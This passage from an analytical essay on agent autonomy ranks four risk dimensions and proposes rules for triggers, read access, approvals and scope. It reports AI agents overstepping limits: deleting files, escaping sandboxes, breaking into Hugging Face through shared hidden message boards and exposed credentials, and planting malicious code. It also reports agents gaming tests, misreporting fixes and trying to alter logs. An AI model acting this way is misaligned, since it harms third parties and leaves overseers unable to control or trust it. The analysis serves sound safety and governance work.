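Researchers don't agree on what a profile should contain either. Lassiter and Bent organize their survey around five dimensions, which include learning and consistency over time but not generality. Neither their list nor Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's has a separate entry for what starts the agent. Goal complexity and generality also depend mostly on the agent's capability, which an owner can't adjust the way she can adjust a trigger or a permission.

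A profile can also be written in words instead of numbers. For set-up B it could read: "Starts on every incoming message, reads the whole mailbox, asks before sending or deleting, and can write to anyone." That takes longer to read than "level 4", but the owner could check each part against her settings. Where a single level is more practical, its name should describe what it measures. "User approves consequential actions" would be harder to misread than "level 4 autonomy", because readers wouldn't expect it to cover what starts the agent.

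## Which dimension drives risk most

An autonomy profile lists four settings but doesn't rank them. Someone with one afternoon to make an email agent safer has to choose which setting to change, and there is a reasonable case for each.

### A case for each dimension

An agent that starts itself gets many more chances to go wrong. OpenClaw's heartbeat starts 48 runs a day, or about 17,500 a year, while an owner who makes one request each working day starts about 250. If all runs were equally risky, the heartbeat would lead to 70 times as many mistakes. Fewer people would see them happen, too. Someone who has just typed a request is probably waiting for the result, and will stop asking if the results are bad. A timer keeps starting runs regardless, much as MCAS kept pushing the 737 MAX's nose down while its sensor was wrong. But more runs usually mean more useful work. If an agent answers ten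 times as many emails and makes ten times as many mistakes, each email is as risky as before.

Information gathering matters most if the main danger is an attacker. Attackers usually reach an agent through something it reads, and an agent can only leak what it has read or worked out. An attacker who controls an agent will look for the most damaging action available, whereas many ordinary mistakes are harmless. Reading can also give an agent more power, as when the PocketOS agent found an access token in an unrelated file. But text planted by an attacker can do little damage if the agent can't send or change anything.

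The case that action autonomy drives risk most comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that risks grow as people cede control to an agent. An error that would only produce a wrong answer in a question-answering model can lead a model that chooses tools to use the wrong one, and over many steps one error can cause the next. Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and drew up a list of values from these, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They judged how more autonomy would affect each. For some, such as assistiveness, they expected benefits as well as risks.

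They reached this conclusion by reasoning and didn't measure how much harm each level causes. Their levels describe how much of the program the model controls, so the levels support approval only as one way for people to keep control. The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues offers some indirect support, since people coped worse with failures once automation chose the actions. Approval can also stop a wrong action whatever caused it.

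Limiting an agent's scope of effect reduces harm even when nobody predicts a mistake or notices it in time. An agent with a $200 spending limit can't spend $10,000, even if an attacker has taken it over and its owner has stopped reading its requests. This works only if the agent can't ignore or bypass the limit.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model makes the four easier to compare. An agent's expected loss per day is

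$$L = n \times a \times q \times u \times c,$$

where $n$ is the number of runs per day, $a$ is the number of actions per run, $q$ is the chance that an action is wrong, $u$ is the share of wrong actions that nobody catches in time, and $c$ is the loss from each of those. Initiation mainly affects $n$, information gathering affects $q$, action autonomy affects $u$, and scope of effect limits $c$.

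Suppose an agent makes 10 runs a day with 20 actions each, and one action in 1,000 is wrong. Its owner catches half of the wrong actions, and each one the owner misses costs $10. The expected loss is $10 \times 20 \times 0.001 \times 0.5 \times 10$, or $1 a day. The table shows how changing one factor at a time affects this loss.

| Change | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|
| None | $1 |
| Nobody approves actions, so nobody catches the wrong ones | $2 |
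| The agent makes 200 runs a day | $20 |
| Planted text makes 5% of actions wrong | $50 |
| Each uncaught mistake costs $10,000 | $1,000 |
| All four changes | $2,000,000 |

These numbers are illustrative, and different ones would give a different ranking. Every factor has the same weight in the formula, because halving any one halves the loss. Scope ranks first in the table because the cost of a mistake rises by a factor of 1,000, while the uncaught share can only double from 0.5 to 1.

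Approval would matter much more with a better approver. If the owner normally caught 999 of every 1,000 wrong actions, removing her approval would also multiply the loss by 1,000. Scope would matter less if the agent's most expensive possible mistake cost $20, because widening it from the $10 baseline could at most double the loss.

Which factor to change first also depends on how much work the change takes, so it isn't always the factor that can vary most. Halving the number of runs lowers risk as much as halving the harm from each mistake, and it may take an owner only one settings change, whereas reducing the harm might take weeks of work on her systems.

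The factors also affect each other. At 200 runs a day, the agent takes 4,000 actions, and approving them at the earlier 16 seconds each would take the owner almost 18 hours. She can't do that, so the uncaught share would rise towards 1 and the loss towards $40 a day, not $20. Reading can raise the cost of a mistake as well as its probability if the agent finds a password.

The average also leaves out how mistakes cluster. An agent that misunderstands a rule may apply it wrongly in every run that day. In the baseline example, an error rate of one action in 1,000 could mean that all 200 actions go wrong on one day in 1,000. The average loss would still be $1 a day, but the whole $1,000 would be lost on a single day. Copies of an agent that share a model and instructions are especially likely to fail together.

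### Overreach in four coding products

Some of the best data on how often agents take wrong actions comes from *Overeager Coding Agents*, in which Qu and colleagues built 500 harmless programming tasks containing traps that gave agents a chance to overreach. They tested 15 combinations of four coding products and six models, in about 7,500 runs. A run counted as overreach if the agent triggered at least one trap, for example by deleting a file that the request didn't cover. In one run, Claude Code had to make a failing test pass. It rewrote the authorization check to let every user through, then reported the problem as fixed.

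OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three more permissive products overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. The table shows results for the three models that ran in all four products, along with each product's average in a later test by the same team.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Later test, average of five models |
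|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 36.2% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 14.6% |

The original test at first seems to be strong evidence that approval drives risk most. With Sonnet 4.6 as the model in both, the rate was 25 times as high in Claude Code as in OpenHands. OpenHands didn't achieve its low rate by doing less work, since it completed slightly more of the tasks than the others.

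But human approval can't explain the difference, because Qu and colleagues switched off interactive confirmation in all four products, including OpenHands. The products also differ in the instructions they give the model, the tools they offer and how they manage long tasks, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these differences. In one run, OpenHands deleted a folder without asking, even though a file inside contained an instruction not to delete the folder. In a repeat of the test, OpenHands overreached in 20% of clean-up tasks, compared with 8% for Claude Code, although OpenHands's overall rate was still much lower.

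The later test, *SNARE*, reversed the ranking. Qu and colleagues found that OpenHands overreached most, in 57.2% of runs with one model. Their new scoring counted any file added or deleted without a request as overreach, and the original traps often missed such changes. They also put more pressure on the agents, for example by adding a line about an urgent deadline. They concentrated on the kinds of task that caused the most trouble and used different versions of some models. A product's place in either ranking therefore depends heavily on what the test counts.

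The frequency of overreach is also a poor guide to its severity. In the original test, Claude Code overreached more than twice as often with Sonnet 4.6 as with GLM-4.6, but it triggered only 14 of the most serious traps with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 39 with GLM-4.6. In the loss model, Sonnet 4.6 had a higher $q$, but its typical mistake probably had a lower $c$.

A written limit in the prompt had less effect than the first results suggested. Claude Code's jump from zero to 17.1%, described earlier, came from running GLM-4.6 on 76 hand-picked tasks. Across the 500 tasks, which varied in many other ways, the rate was 14.4% with no stated limit and 11.8% with an explicit one. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

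The tests don't show how much of the difference between products comes from approval. Measuring that would require running the same product and model on the same tasks, with a person approving actions in some runs and not in others.

### High autonomy with little at stake

For the sample of customers' tool calls described earlier, Anthropic had Claude give each call two scores from 1 to 10, one for autonomy (how independently the agent was working) and one for risk (how much harm a mistake could do). The company then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

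| What the agents did | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checked a system's health during scheduled heartbeats | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieved patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moved reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Hid code for stealing access keys in ordinary software | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The health checks start by themselves and need little human direction, but they hardly change anything. The laboratory agents follow explicit instructions, but a mistake could injure someone. A rule that applied only above a certain autonomy score would cover the health checks but not the laboratory agents. With the medical records, the main risk is that an agent reads them.

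These examples show that autonomy and risk don't always rise together, but not how often this happens, because Anthropic chose examples that were extreme on one score or the other. Its autonomy score also combines initiation with action autonomy, since it measures whether an agent works independently or follows explicit human instructions. Claude's scores are rough, and some of the calls may not have had real effects. For example, Anthropic thinks many of the attempts to steal data were security tests.

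The health checks also don't show that autonomy is harmless. People may let agents work independently mainly where mistakes do little harm. If so, the low stakes explain the high autonomy, and the same freedom could be dangerous in the laboratory. Anthropic found few groups of calls that scored high on both risk and autonomy, which fits this explanation. In addition, about 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.

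### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well they could find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's staff started the runs and intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, they used fewer safeguards than in OpenAI's public products, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

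The isolated computers shared one service, which the agents could use to install software. In May, during training, agents started leaving notes for each other there, and some found a way to reach the internet through it. Staff rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, which erased the notes. As Axios reports, the staff didn't know this message board existed. When the tests resumed, the agents built another one.

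About 1,200 agents used the new board in one week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an investigation by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. Mollick says roughly 700 joined the attack. These agents found login details that people had accidentally made public, shared them, and used them to get into Hugging Face's servers to look for information that would help them pass the test.

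Much of this effort was pointless because the scoring system only checked the answers, and most of the agents already had the right ones by cheating. They thought the system would also check how they had found the answers.

The known damage was limited, though it could have been far worse given how much access the agents had. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI (2026) later said agents had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services.

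People started every run, so a ban on agents starting themselves would not have prevented the break-in. But initiation also includes adopting new goals during a run, which some agents did. They stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might help the group. They would still have had a reason to do this after finishing their own tasks, so it was more than a means to the assigned goal.

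No person approved the agents' individual actions. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, but another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. That message resembled approval, but the agent that sent it had no authority over Hugging Face's servers. Information gathering also contributed, since agents picked up goals and instructions, such as this message, by reading what others had written.

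The most obvious failure was in scope. OpenAI intended each agent to affect only one isolated computer, but the agents combined several weaknesses to escape it. Earlier runs also widened the scope of later ones. In a separate test, another model found a key that previous agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

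OpenAI also missed chances to limit the damage. One of its teams had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI began stopping the tests only on July 19, after a security alert and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

The case supports limiting scope, because a test became an attack on another company when the limits failed, but it also shows that such limits can fail. Suppose a sandbox keeps the loss from a normal mistake to $10, but one mistake in 10,000 gets past it and costs $1 million. The average loss per mistake is then about $110, of which $100 comes from the rare escapes. If capable agents can often find a way out, the size of the sandbox may matter less than how soon someone notices an escape.

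### Eleven incidents on all four dimensions

Other cases help show whether the Hugging Face break-in was typical. Some of the most similar occurred that month, when the UK AI Security Institute tested agents. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including the attempt to plant malicious code in a software project, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*. They didn't have to escape to reach the internet. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute had given them access, had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and had no dedicated system for watching the test in real time.

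The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* describes a more ordinary failure. The investor Matt Shumer reported that a coding agent in a high-autonomy mode had deleted most of the files in his home directory during a clean-up task. In a 2025 case, the users intended harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*, a group linked to the Chinese state reportedly used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of an espionage campaign.

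The table codes these cases and the main incidents from earlier sections. The ReLeak attack is a demonstration by researchers, with no known victims.

| Incident | Initiation | Information gathering | Action autonomy | Scope of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer Yue's inbox | Owner's request | Her real inbox | Nothing enforced her instruction to wait | Whole inbox |
| PocketOS database | Routine task | Found an access token in an unrelated file | No approval | Live database and its backups |
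| Replit database | User's task | Live database | No approval, despite an instruction to change nothing | Live database |
| Shumer's files | User's clean-up task | His home directory | High-autonomy mode | Most of his files |
| Gym waiting list | User's request | Found a flaw in the booking system | No approval | Other people's bookings |
| Operator's egg purchase | User's request | Shopping sites | Bought before the user could step in | User's money |
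| Hugging Face break-in | Staff, then some new goals from agents | Other agents' messages and exposed login details | No approval by a person | Escaped to outside systems |
| UK institute's tests | Researchers | Open internet | One attack needed a stranger to accept the code | Live internet |
| OpenClaw agents | Often strangers' messages | Owners' mail and files | No approval by the owner | Any command on the agent's machine |
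| ReLeak attack on Copilot | User's request | Attacker's email | No approval before data leaked | Data Copilot could reach |
| Espionage campaign | Attackers | Targets' data | Attackers supervised it | Targets' systems |

People who controlled or used the agent started the run in ten of these eleven cases. Whether this rules out initiation as a major cause depends on how common self-started runs are, and nobody has published a reliable figure. If one run in eleven were self-started, we would expect about one self-started case in the table even if those runs were no more or less risky than others. Many of the incidents also happened before always-on agents reached a mass market, so a similar table in a year might look different.

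In nine cases, the harmful step did not need approval from anyone with the right to refuse it. The exceptions are the espionage campaign, where the people in charge wanted the harm, and the attack in which the UK institute's agent needed a software maintainer to accept its code. The database records no real-world harm from the institute's tests, but the maintainer may not be the only reason, because the institute's staff detected and contained the activity.

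This makes approval look more effective than the table's evidence supports. When a person refuses a bad action, there is usually no incident to report, so the table leaves out cases where approval worked. It also leaves out many cases where approval failed, though the earlier reports about users' files include some.

Scope has a similar problem. An agent can only do harm that its scope allows, so every harmful incident involves enough scope by definition. A more informative question is whether the agent could change things that its task didn't require. The PocketOS agent didn't need the live database, and Operator didn't need to buy eggs to find cheap ones. The case of Yue's agent is less clear, because cleaning out an inbox involves deleting mail.

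### Why a longer list doesn't settle it

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception. Both occurred in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence of its actions, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

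METR gathered most of the list for a report covering February and March 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. In July, some of OpenAI's agents tried to delete or alter records of their actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. These attempts may not have succeeded, but they make METR's conclusion less reassuring for newer agents.

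The way METR selected the cases limits what they can show about the four dimensions. METR picked 18 from more than 100 examples of cheating in its own tests, choosing the ones that seemed most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents. Anthropic's reports on its models supplied 21 of these, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more about such behaviour. Companies supplied the remaining two anonymously. METR also warns that companies may have failed to catch or report much more severe incidents.

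The list covers only deliberate actions, so it also leaves out honest mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by accident can do its owner as much harm as one that ignores her wishes, and such accidents may be far more common. METR's scores measure how much oversight it would take to catch or stop an agent, not the size of the loss, so a carefully hidden attempt to cheat on a test could score higher than the loss of a company's database.

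### A qualified ranking

The answer depends partly on whether the concern is the worst loss an agent could cause or its average loss over time.

For the worst case, scope of effect comes first, almost by definition.

The agent in the baseline example makes one uncaught mistake every ten days, or 36.5 a year. If one in 1,000 of these mistakes is a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 3.6%. With 200 runs a day and no approval, the agent would make 1,460 uncaught mistakes a year, and the chance would be about 77%. The extra runs and the lack of approval make a disaster far more likely, but the agent's permissions determine how bad it can be.

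Information gathering ranks second for the worst case because an attacker can aim for the most damaging action and an agent may find credentials that widen its scope. Action autonomy ranks third. Human approval can prevent a disaster, but people approved a substantial share of bad requests in the experiments described earlier. Initiation ranks last because a single run can be enough to cause a disaster, but it ranks higher if one event can start hundreds of copies at once.

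For average loss, scope probably still comes first, because the harm from a mistake can range from a few wasted seconds to the loss of a business. The order of the others is much less certain. At the error rates that Hossain and colleagues found, removing approval would multiply the loss by roughly two to four. Switching from one run a day to a half-hourly heartbeat would multiply the number of runs by 48. Initiation therefore matters more than action autonomy for total loss, but less for loss per run, unless self-started runs are riskier or people watch them less closely.

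How high information gathering ranks depends on who can write what the agent reads. It may rank last for an agent that reads only its owner's trusted files, and second for one that answers mail from strangers. For set-up B, I therefore expect that limiting outgoing mail would reduce the worst loss more than preventing incoming mail from starting the agent.

### What would change the ranking

The case for putting scope first would be weaker if agents often got past the limits on their permissions, because those limits would no longer cap the loss. Monitoring and the decision to run the agent at all would then matter more.

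Initiation would rank higher as a driver of risk if self-started runs turned out to go wrong more often than requested ones, or if their mistakes went unnoticed for longer. To compare how often each kind goes wrong, researchers would need to count the runs without incidents as well, which incident lists leave out.

Action autonomy would rank higher as a driver of risk if people caught nearly all serious mistakes in their normal work. The laboratory figures may understate how many mistakes an accountant catches when approving three large payments a week, and overstate how many someone catches when approving hundreds of routine emails. An experiment that varied only approval, with the same product, model and tasks, would give a much better estimate of its effect than a comparison between products.

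Better incident records would help investigators compare all four dimensions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators should examine the tools an agent used and its written reasoning. In its example, an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed the system until the computer no longer worked. The agent's reasoning might show why it kept going. For that comparison, investigators would also need to know what started the run, who could have refused each change, which permissions the agent had and how much the damage cost.

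## How rules should treat each dimension

Anyone writing a rule for "autonomous" agents would have to decide whether set-up A or set-up B counts as autonomous. The main existing texts mostly avoid the problem by leaving out what starts an agent.

Only one of them, the EU's AI Act, is binding law. Its human-oversight duties, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, or built into certain regulated products. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for the products, according to an annotated copy of *Article 14*. An agent that answers supplier mail is probably not high-risk, but the same agent with the same permissions could be if its owner used it to screen job applicants.

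Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Following it is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

The United States is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on how organizations should identify agents and control their access (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). It still calls the resulting project "potential" in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

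The NIST project would start with agents inside organizations, so it would not at first cover a consumer's agent that logs in to her bank. Banks are already arguing about such agents. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026), who runs the AI governance group EqualAI, reports that one agent called a bank without authorization to file a complaint, and that Schwab is blocking unauthorized agents.

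The duties proposed below go further than any of these texts.

### A record of triggers and a limit on starts

Article 14 requires a stop button, or something similar, that halts a high-risk system in a safe state. But stopping a run doesn't remove its trigger. If the owner in set-up B stops her agent halfway through a bad draft, the next email from a supplier starts it again.

One of IMDA's case studies does restrict initiation. OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses agents to draft memos on where customers' wealth came from, and they run "only when triggered by predefined workflows". Set-up B would satisfy this rule, because the owner's rule about incoming mail is a predefined workflow. OCBC's rule prevents an agent from deciding to start, but it doesn't specify which outsiders may trigger the workflow.

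The first proposal is that the harness should keep a trigger record for each agent, listing every event that can start it, who set up that trigger, who can set it off and who can remove it. The log of each run should record its immediate trigger and the earliest trigger outside the agents. IMDA already recommends a central catalogue of agents and their permissions, so a company could add triggers to that. The owner of a small office won't maintain a trigger record by hand, so the developer should have to generate it for her.

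The second proposal is a limit on how often an agent may start without a person's request. Set-up B handles about 40 messages a day, so a limit of 80 runs a day would leave room for busy days. If a fault made the mail program announce the same message every ten seconds, an agent without a limit would run 8,640 times a day, while the limited one would stop after about 13 minutes.

The limit would let anyone shut out the real suppliers by sending 80 emails. A further limit of ten runs per sender would make this harder, though an attacker could use several addresses. Messages over the limit should wait for the owner.

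Triggers that an agent creates for itself need a tighter rule. A person should confirm any repeating job, and the job should have an end date. The message check that an OpenClaw agent scheduled for itself had no end date.

Triggers that people create should expire too. Bucci and colleagues argue that a permission should end when its justification does, and that a fixed end date is only a practical aid. But a harness can check a date much more easily than a justification, so an enforceable rule would probably have to use dates. For example, the owner's mail rule could lapse after six months unless she renewed it.

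### Read access for a stated purpose

Article 14 doesn't limit what a system may read. In Europe, the main law that does is the GDPR, which protects personal data. Safin and Balta count it among the hard limits on an agent's access, but it wouldn't cover most of a supplier's confidential prices, because they aren't personal data.

IMDA recommends giving an agent only the data its task requires, and never more than the user is allowed to see. Working out what the task requires is difficult. Booth and colleagues ask, but do not answer, how to do this when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. They also leave open how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, as in the example of the mailbox whose separate messages together reveal a planned sale.

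The companies in IMDA's case studies treat reading very differently. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without approval but needs approval to fetch a web page. Requiring approval for web pages makes sense because a web request can send data out. Letting an agent read files freely is safe only if the files contain no secrets. The PocketOS agent, for example, found its access token in a file.

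Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, is stricter with the agent that runs its monthly payroll. For each payroll cycle, the human resources director issues a digital credential that names the employee records the agent may use. Salaries and bank details stay in protected hardware, which does the calculations. The agent sees only reference codes. It doesn't need to see the data because ordinary software can calculate a salary, but an agent that answers a complaint has to read it.

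A rule based on purpose could work for both kinds of agent. Each grant of read access should state what it is for, which sources it covers and when it ends, and the harness should block everything else. The list of sources matters because a purpose such as "run my office" would otherwise cover the whole mailbox. In set-up B, a grant for answering one supplier might cover correspondence with that supplier and the current price list, but not letters from the bank. If the agent needed a courier's message about a lost parcel, it could ask for access to that message for one run.

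### Approval for acts that are hard to undo

For most high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, but it doesn't require them to approve it beforehand. This is useful for a ranking of job applicants that nobody has acted on yet, but nobody can reverse an email after it has been sent.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule has exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where it is disproportionate under the law.

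IMDA bases its advice on the consequences of each action. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. Read literally, the last example includes even a one-line thank-you message.

A case study from Dayos, a business software company, shows how hard reversibility is to judge. Dayos sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't handle the remaining 10%.

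The first group includes requests for access to systems, which Dayos considers fully reversible. Dayos can withdraw access, but the person will still know what they have read. The user who raised the request also confirms the agent's proposal. Unless Dayos has another check, people may be approving their own access, which is what separation of duties is meant to prevent. Dayos audits a sample of these decisions every two weeks, but that may be too late to prevent a leak.

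The proposed duty is to require approval when an action would be hard to undo, commit the owner to a payment or contract, or give private information to someone new. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which always stops the agent at a set step, from an escalation, where the agent decides whether to stop. The rule should require checkpoints, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask about it. The harness could trigger them using facts it can check, such as the recipient, the attachments, and whether the text matches a template the owner approved.

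Asking the owner less often could also make each approval better. Suppose 30 of her 40 daily replies are acknowledgments that use her templates, and she approves only the other 10. With the most informative display that Hossain and colleagues tested, those 10 decisions would take about 5.5 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for 40 ordinary prompts. Participants also approved far fewer bad requests with that display.

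An approval should cover the exact recipient, text and attachments, and lapse if any of them changes. Bucci and colleagues describe a system that signed permissions and requests separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid permission. Its designers fixed this by using one signature to cover both. If nobody answers an approval request, the action shouldn't happen. IMDA recommends this default when supervisors are unreachable.

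### Scope limits and payments while the buyer is away

IMDA prefers limits that don't depend on the model following instructions. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the organization should block it from calling the tool instead of telling it not to.

Payments are a good model because they already separate who starts a charge from who authorizes it. With a subscription, the merchant starts each monthly charge under permission the cardholder gave earlier. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* extends the idea to purchases by AI agents. AP2 is a technical protocol, not a law, and working groups at FIDO, an industry body that develops login standards, will continue to standardize it.

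When the buyer is present, she sees the final basket and approves it. When she is absent, the protocol works like this:

1. The agent proposes limits, such as "printer paper, at most $60", and the buyer signs them on a screen that no language model controls.
2. The agent chooses a shop, which returns a signed description of the exact purchase.
3. The agent signs that purchase with its own key and presents it together with the buyer's signed limits.
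4. The shop checks the purchase against the limits, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment. Both must use ordinary code for this, not a language model.

The agent decides what to buy and when, but other parties enforce the limits. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so even a hijacked agent couldn't get a $500 purchase past a correctly checked $60 limit.

AP2 also forbids an agent from using the same limits for several purchases. Without this rule, it could spend $60 ten times. But the rule is addressed to the agent, so if the agent might be an attacker, the company supplying the payment details should also refuse a second use. AP2 also provides no way to check whether the buyer wanted a purchase that meets her limits. Its signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute, but it leaves handling the dispute to others.

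Scope rules for other agents should copy the outside enforcement by requiring limits to be set in permissions that the agent can't change. These should limit totals as well as single actions. For example, an email agent could have a maximum number of new recipients per day. Before switching an agent on, its developer or owner should also search the files it can read for passwords and tokens.

### The dispute over mandatory approval

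Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells agents, and approval prompts make them slower to use.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. A law that required more prompts wouldn't make these people read them. Anthropic has made its automated approver the default on several plans, and says it is safer than how a typical user handles prompts. Willison agrees that it is better than constant prompts, but points out that it wouldn't have prevented the action in 11% of cases.

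None of the texts discussed here requires approval of every action. IMDA itself calls continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. The disagreement is about whether the law should require approval for some actions, and Anthropic's argument is weaker on that question.

The best reason to require a person's approval before an agent acts is that intervening afterward can be too late. Vogel recounts how the investor Jason Yeh asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee that it could have prevented by asking him first. Vogel points out that although a mistaken purchase may be refundable, an intimate disclosure can't be taken back.

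She also cites a public record of 59 agent incidents, of which security controls detected only 11. The median incident took 70 days to come to light. Some owners may have known long before the public did, but given these figures, it is still risky to rely on someone stepping in.

Another reason is that the person who saves time by skipping approval may not be the one who suffers from a mistake. If the mailbox owner turns off approval, she saves about 11 minutes a day. If her agent then sends one supplier's prices to a competitor, the supplier bears much of the loss, even though it never agreed to the risk. Anthropic's data on experienced users shows how they prefer to supervise an agent, but it doesn't measure the harm to anyone else.

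These reasons support requiring approval for consequential actions, but not for every search and draft. Bucci and colleagues warn that when checks don't depend on an action's consequences, people grant broad permission just to stop the interruptions. Requiring approval for every action could therefore weaken the approvals that matter most.

### Liability for unapproved acts

Supporters of human approval also argue that someone has to answer for what an agent does. Bucci and colleagues point out that nobody can sanction an agent, only the person or institution behind it. An approval record helps identify that person. When EqualAI had executives work through a simulated crisis, the fictional company's records were not detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent had done, and its vendor contracts didn't say who was responsible for an agent's errors.

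But the law can hold someone liable even if nobody approved the action. In California, according to Vogel, a company can no longer escape a civil claim by blaming the AI's autonomy.

Approval can even make accountability worse if a company uses it to shift blame. Suppose an owner clicks "yes" on a prompt that reads only "Send reply to Ana?", and the hidden draft includes a promise of a 20% discount. The owner never agreed to that discount.

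A fair rule could treat outsiders separately from the owner and the developer. Whoever deploys an agent would answer to outsiders for its actions, approved or not. The developer should then reimburse the deployer if the agent went beyond the request or its settings. If the deployer approved the action, she should bear the loss only for what the prompt showed her. Under this rule, the restaurant would keep Yeh's $200 and Instinct's developer would repay him.

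The PocketOS case would be harder. The agent went beyond its task, but PocketOS's founder had created the powerful token and Railway hadn't made the narrower options obvious. A record of the trigger, permissions and approvals would help a court divide the loss, but the court would still have to decide how much each party was at fault.

Liability might also lead developers to add approvals that no law specifically requires. If one booking in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong booking costs the developer $200, the expected cost is 20 cents per booking. The developer then has a reason to add a confirmation step that prevents these errors, as long as the step loses it less than 20 cents of business per booking. This incentive fails if victims never discover the harm, the developer can't pay, or money can't repair the damage. A legal duty to get approval is easiest to justify in those cases.

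### Different duties for set-ups A and B

| Proposed duty | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger record | Lists the owner's requests and any subagents | Lists the mail rule, its end date and the sender who started each run |
| Limit on starts | Limits the number of subagents | Limits runs per day and per sender |
| Read access | This week's supplier mail and related correspondence | Correspondence with the supplier who wrote |
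| Approval | New approvals for replies that make commitments or disclose private information | Existing approvals for consequential replies, with better displays |
| Scope limits | Known suppliers only, and deleted mail stays recoverable for 30 days | Only the approved draft, sent only to the approved address |

Set-up A would need the bigger change to its approvals. It could still send template acknowledgments by itself, but a reply that accepts a new price would have to wait for the owner to approve it. Ordinary deletions wouldn't need her approval if the mail system kept deleted messages for 30 days and the agent couldn't empty the trash.

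Set-up B already asks for approval before sending or deleting, so most of its new duties concern triggers. It needs a limit on starts because strangers can trigger runs while the owner is away.

When the settings change, the duties should change with them. If the owner lets set-up B send template acknowledgments without her approval, each incoming message can trigger an outgoing one. Two agents could then acknowledge each other's acknowledgments all night, but the limit of ten runs per sender would stop hers after ten replies.

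## How tests should treat each dimension

A duty to limit starts, reading, approvals or permissions is hard to enforce unless someone can test whether an agent meets it. Most existing tests measure whether an agent can do a job, not whether it meets such a duty.

### What a time horizon leaves out

The best-known measure of agents' capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. METR (2026) had noted in January that few tasks in the earlier set were still too hard for the latest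 models.

Set-ups A and B could both use a model with a 27-hour horizon, even though only A sends email without approval. The owner couldn't learn from that figure what starts her agent, what it may read or how much it can delete.

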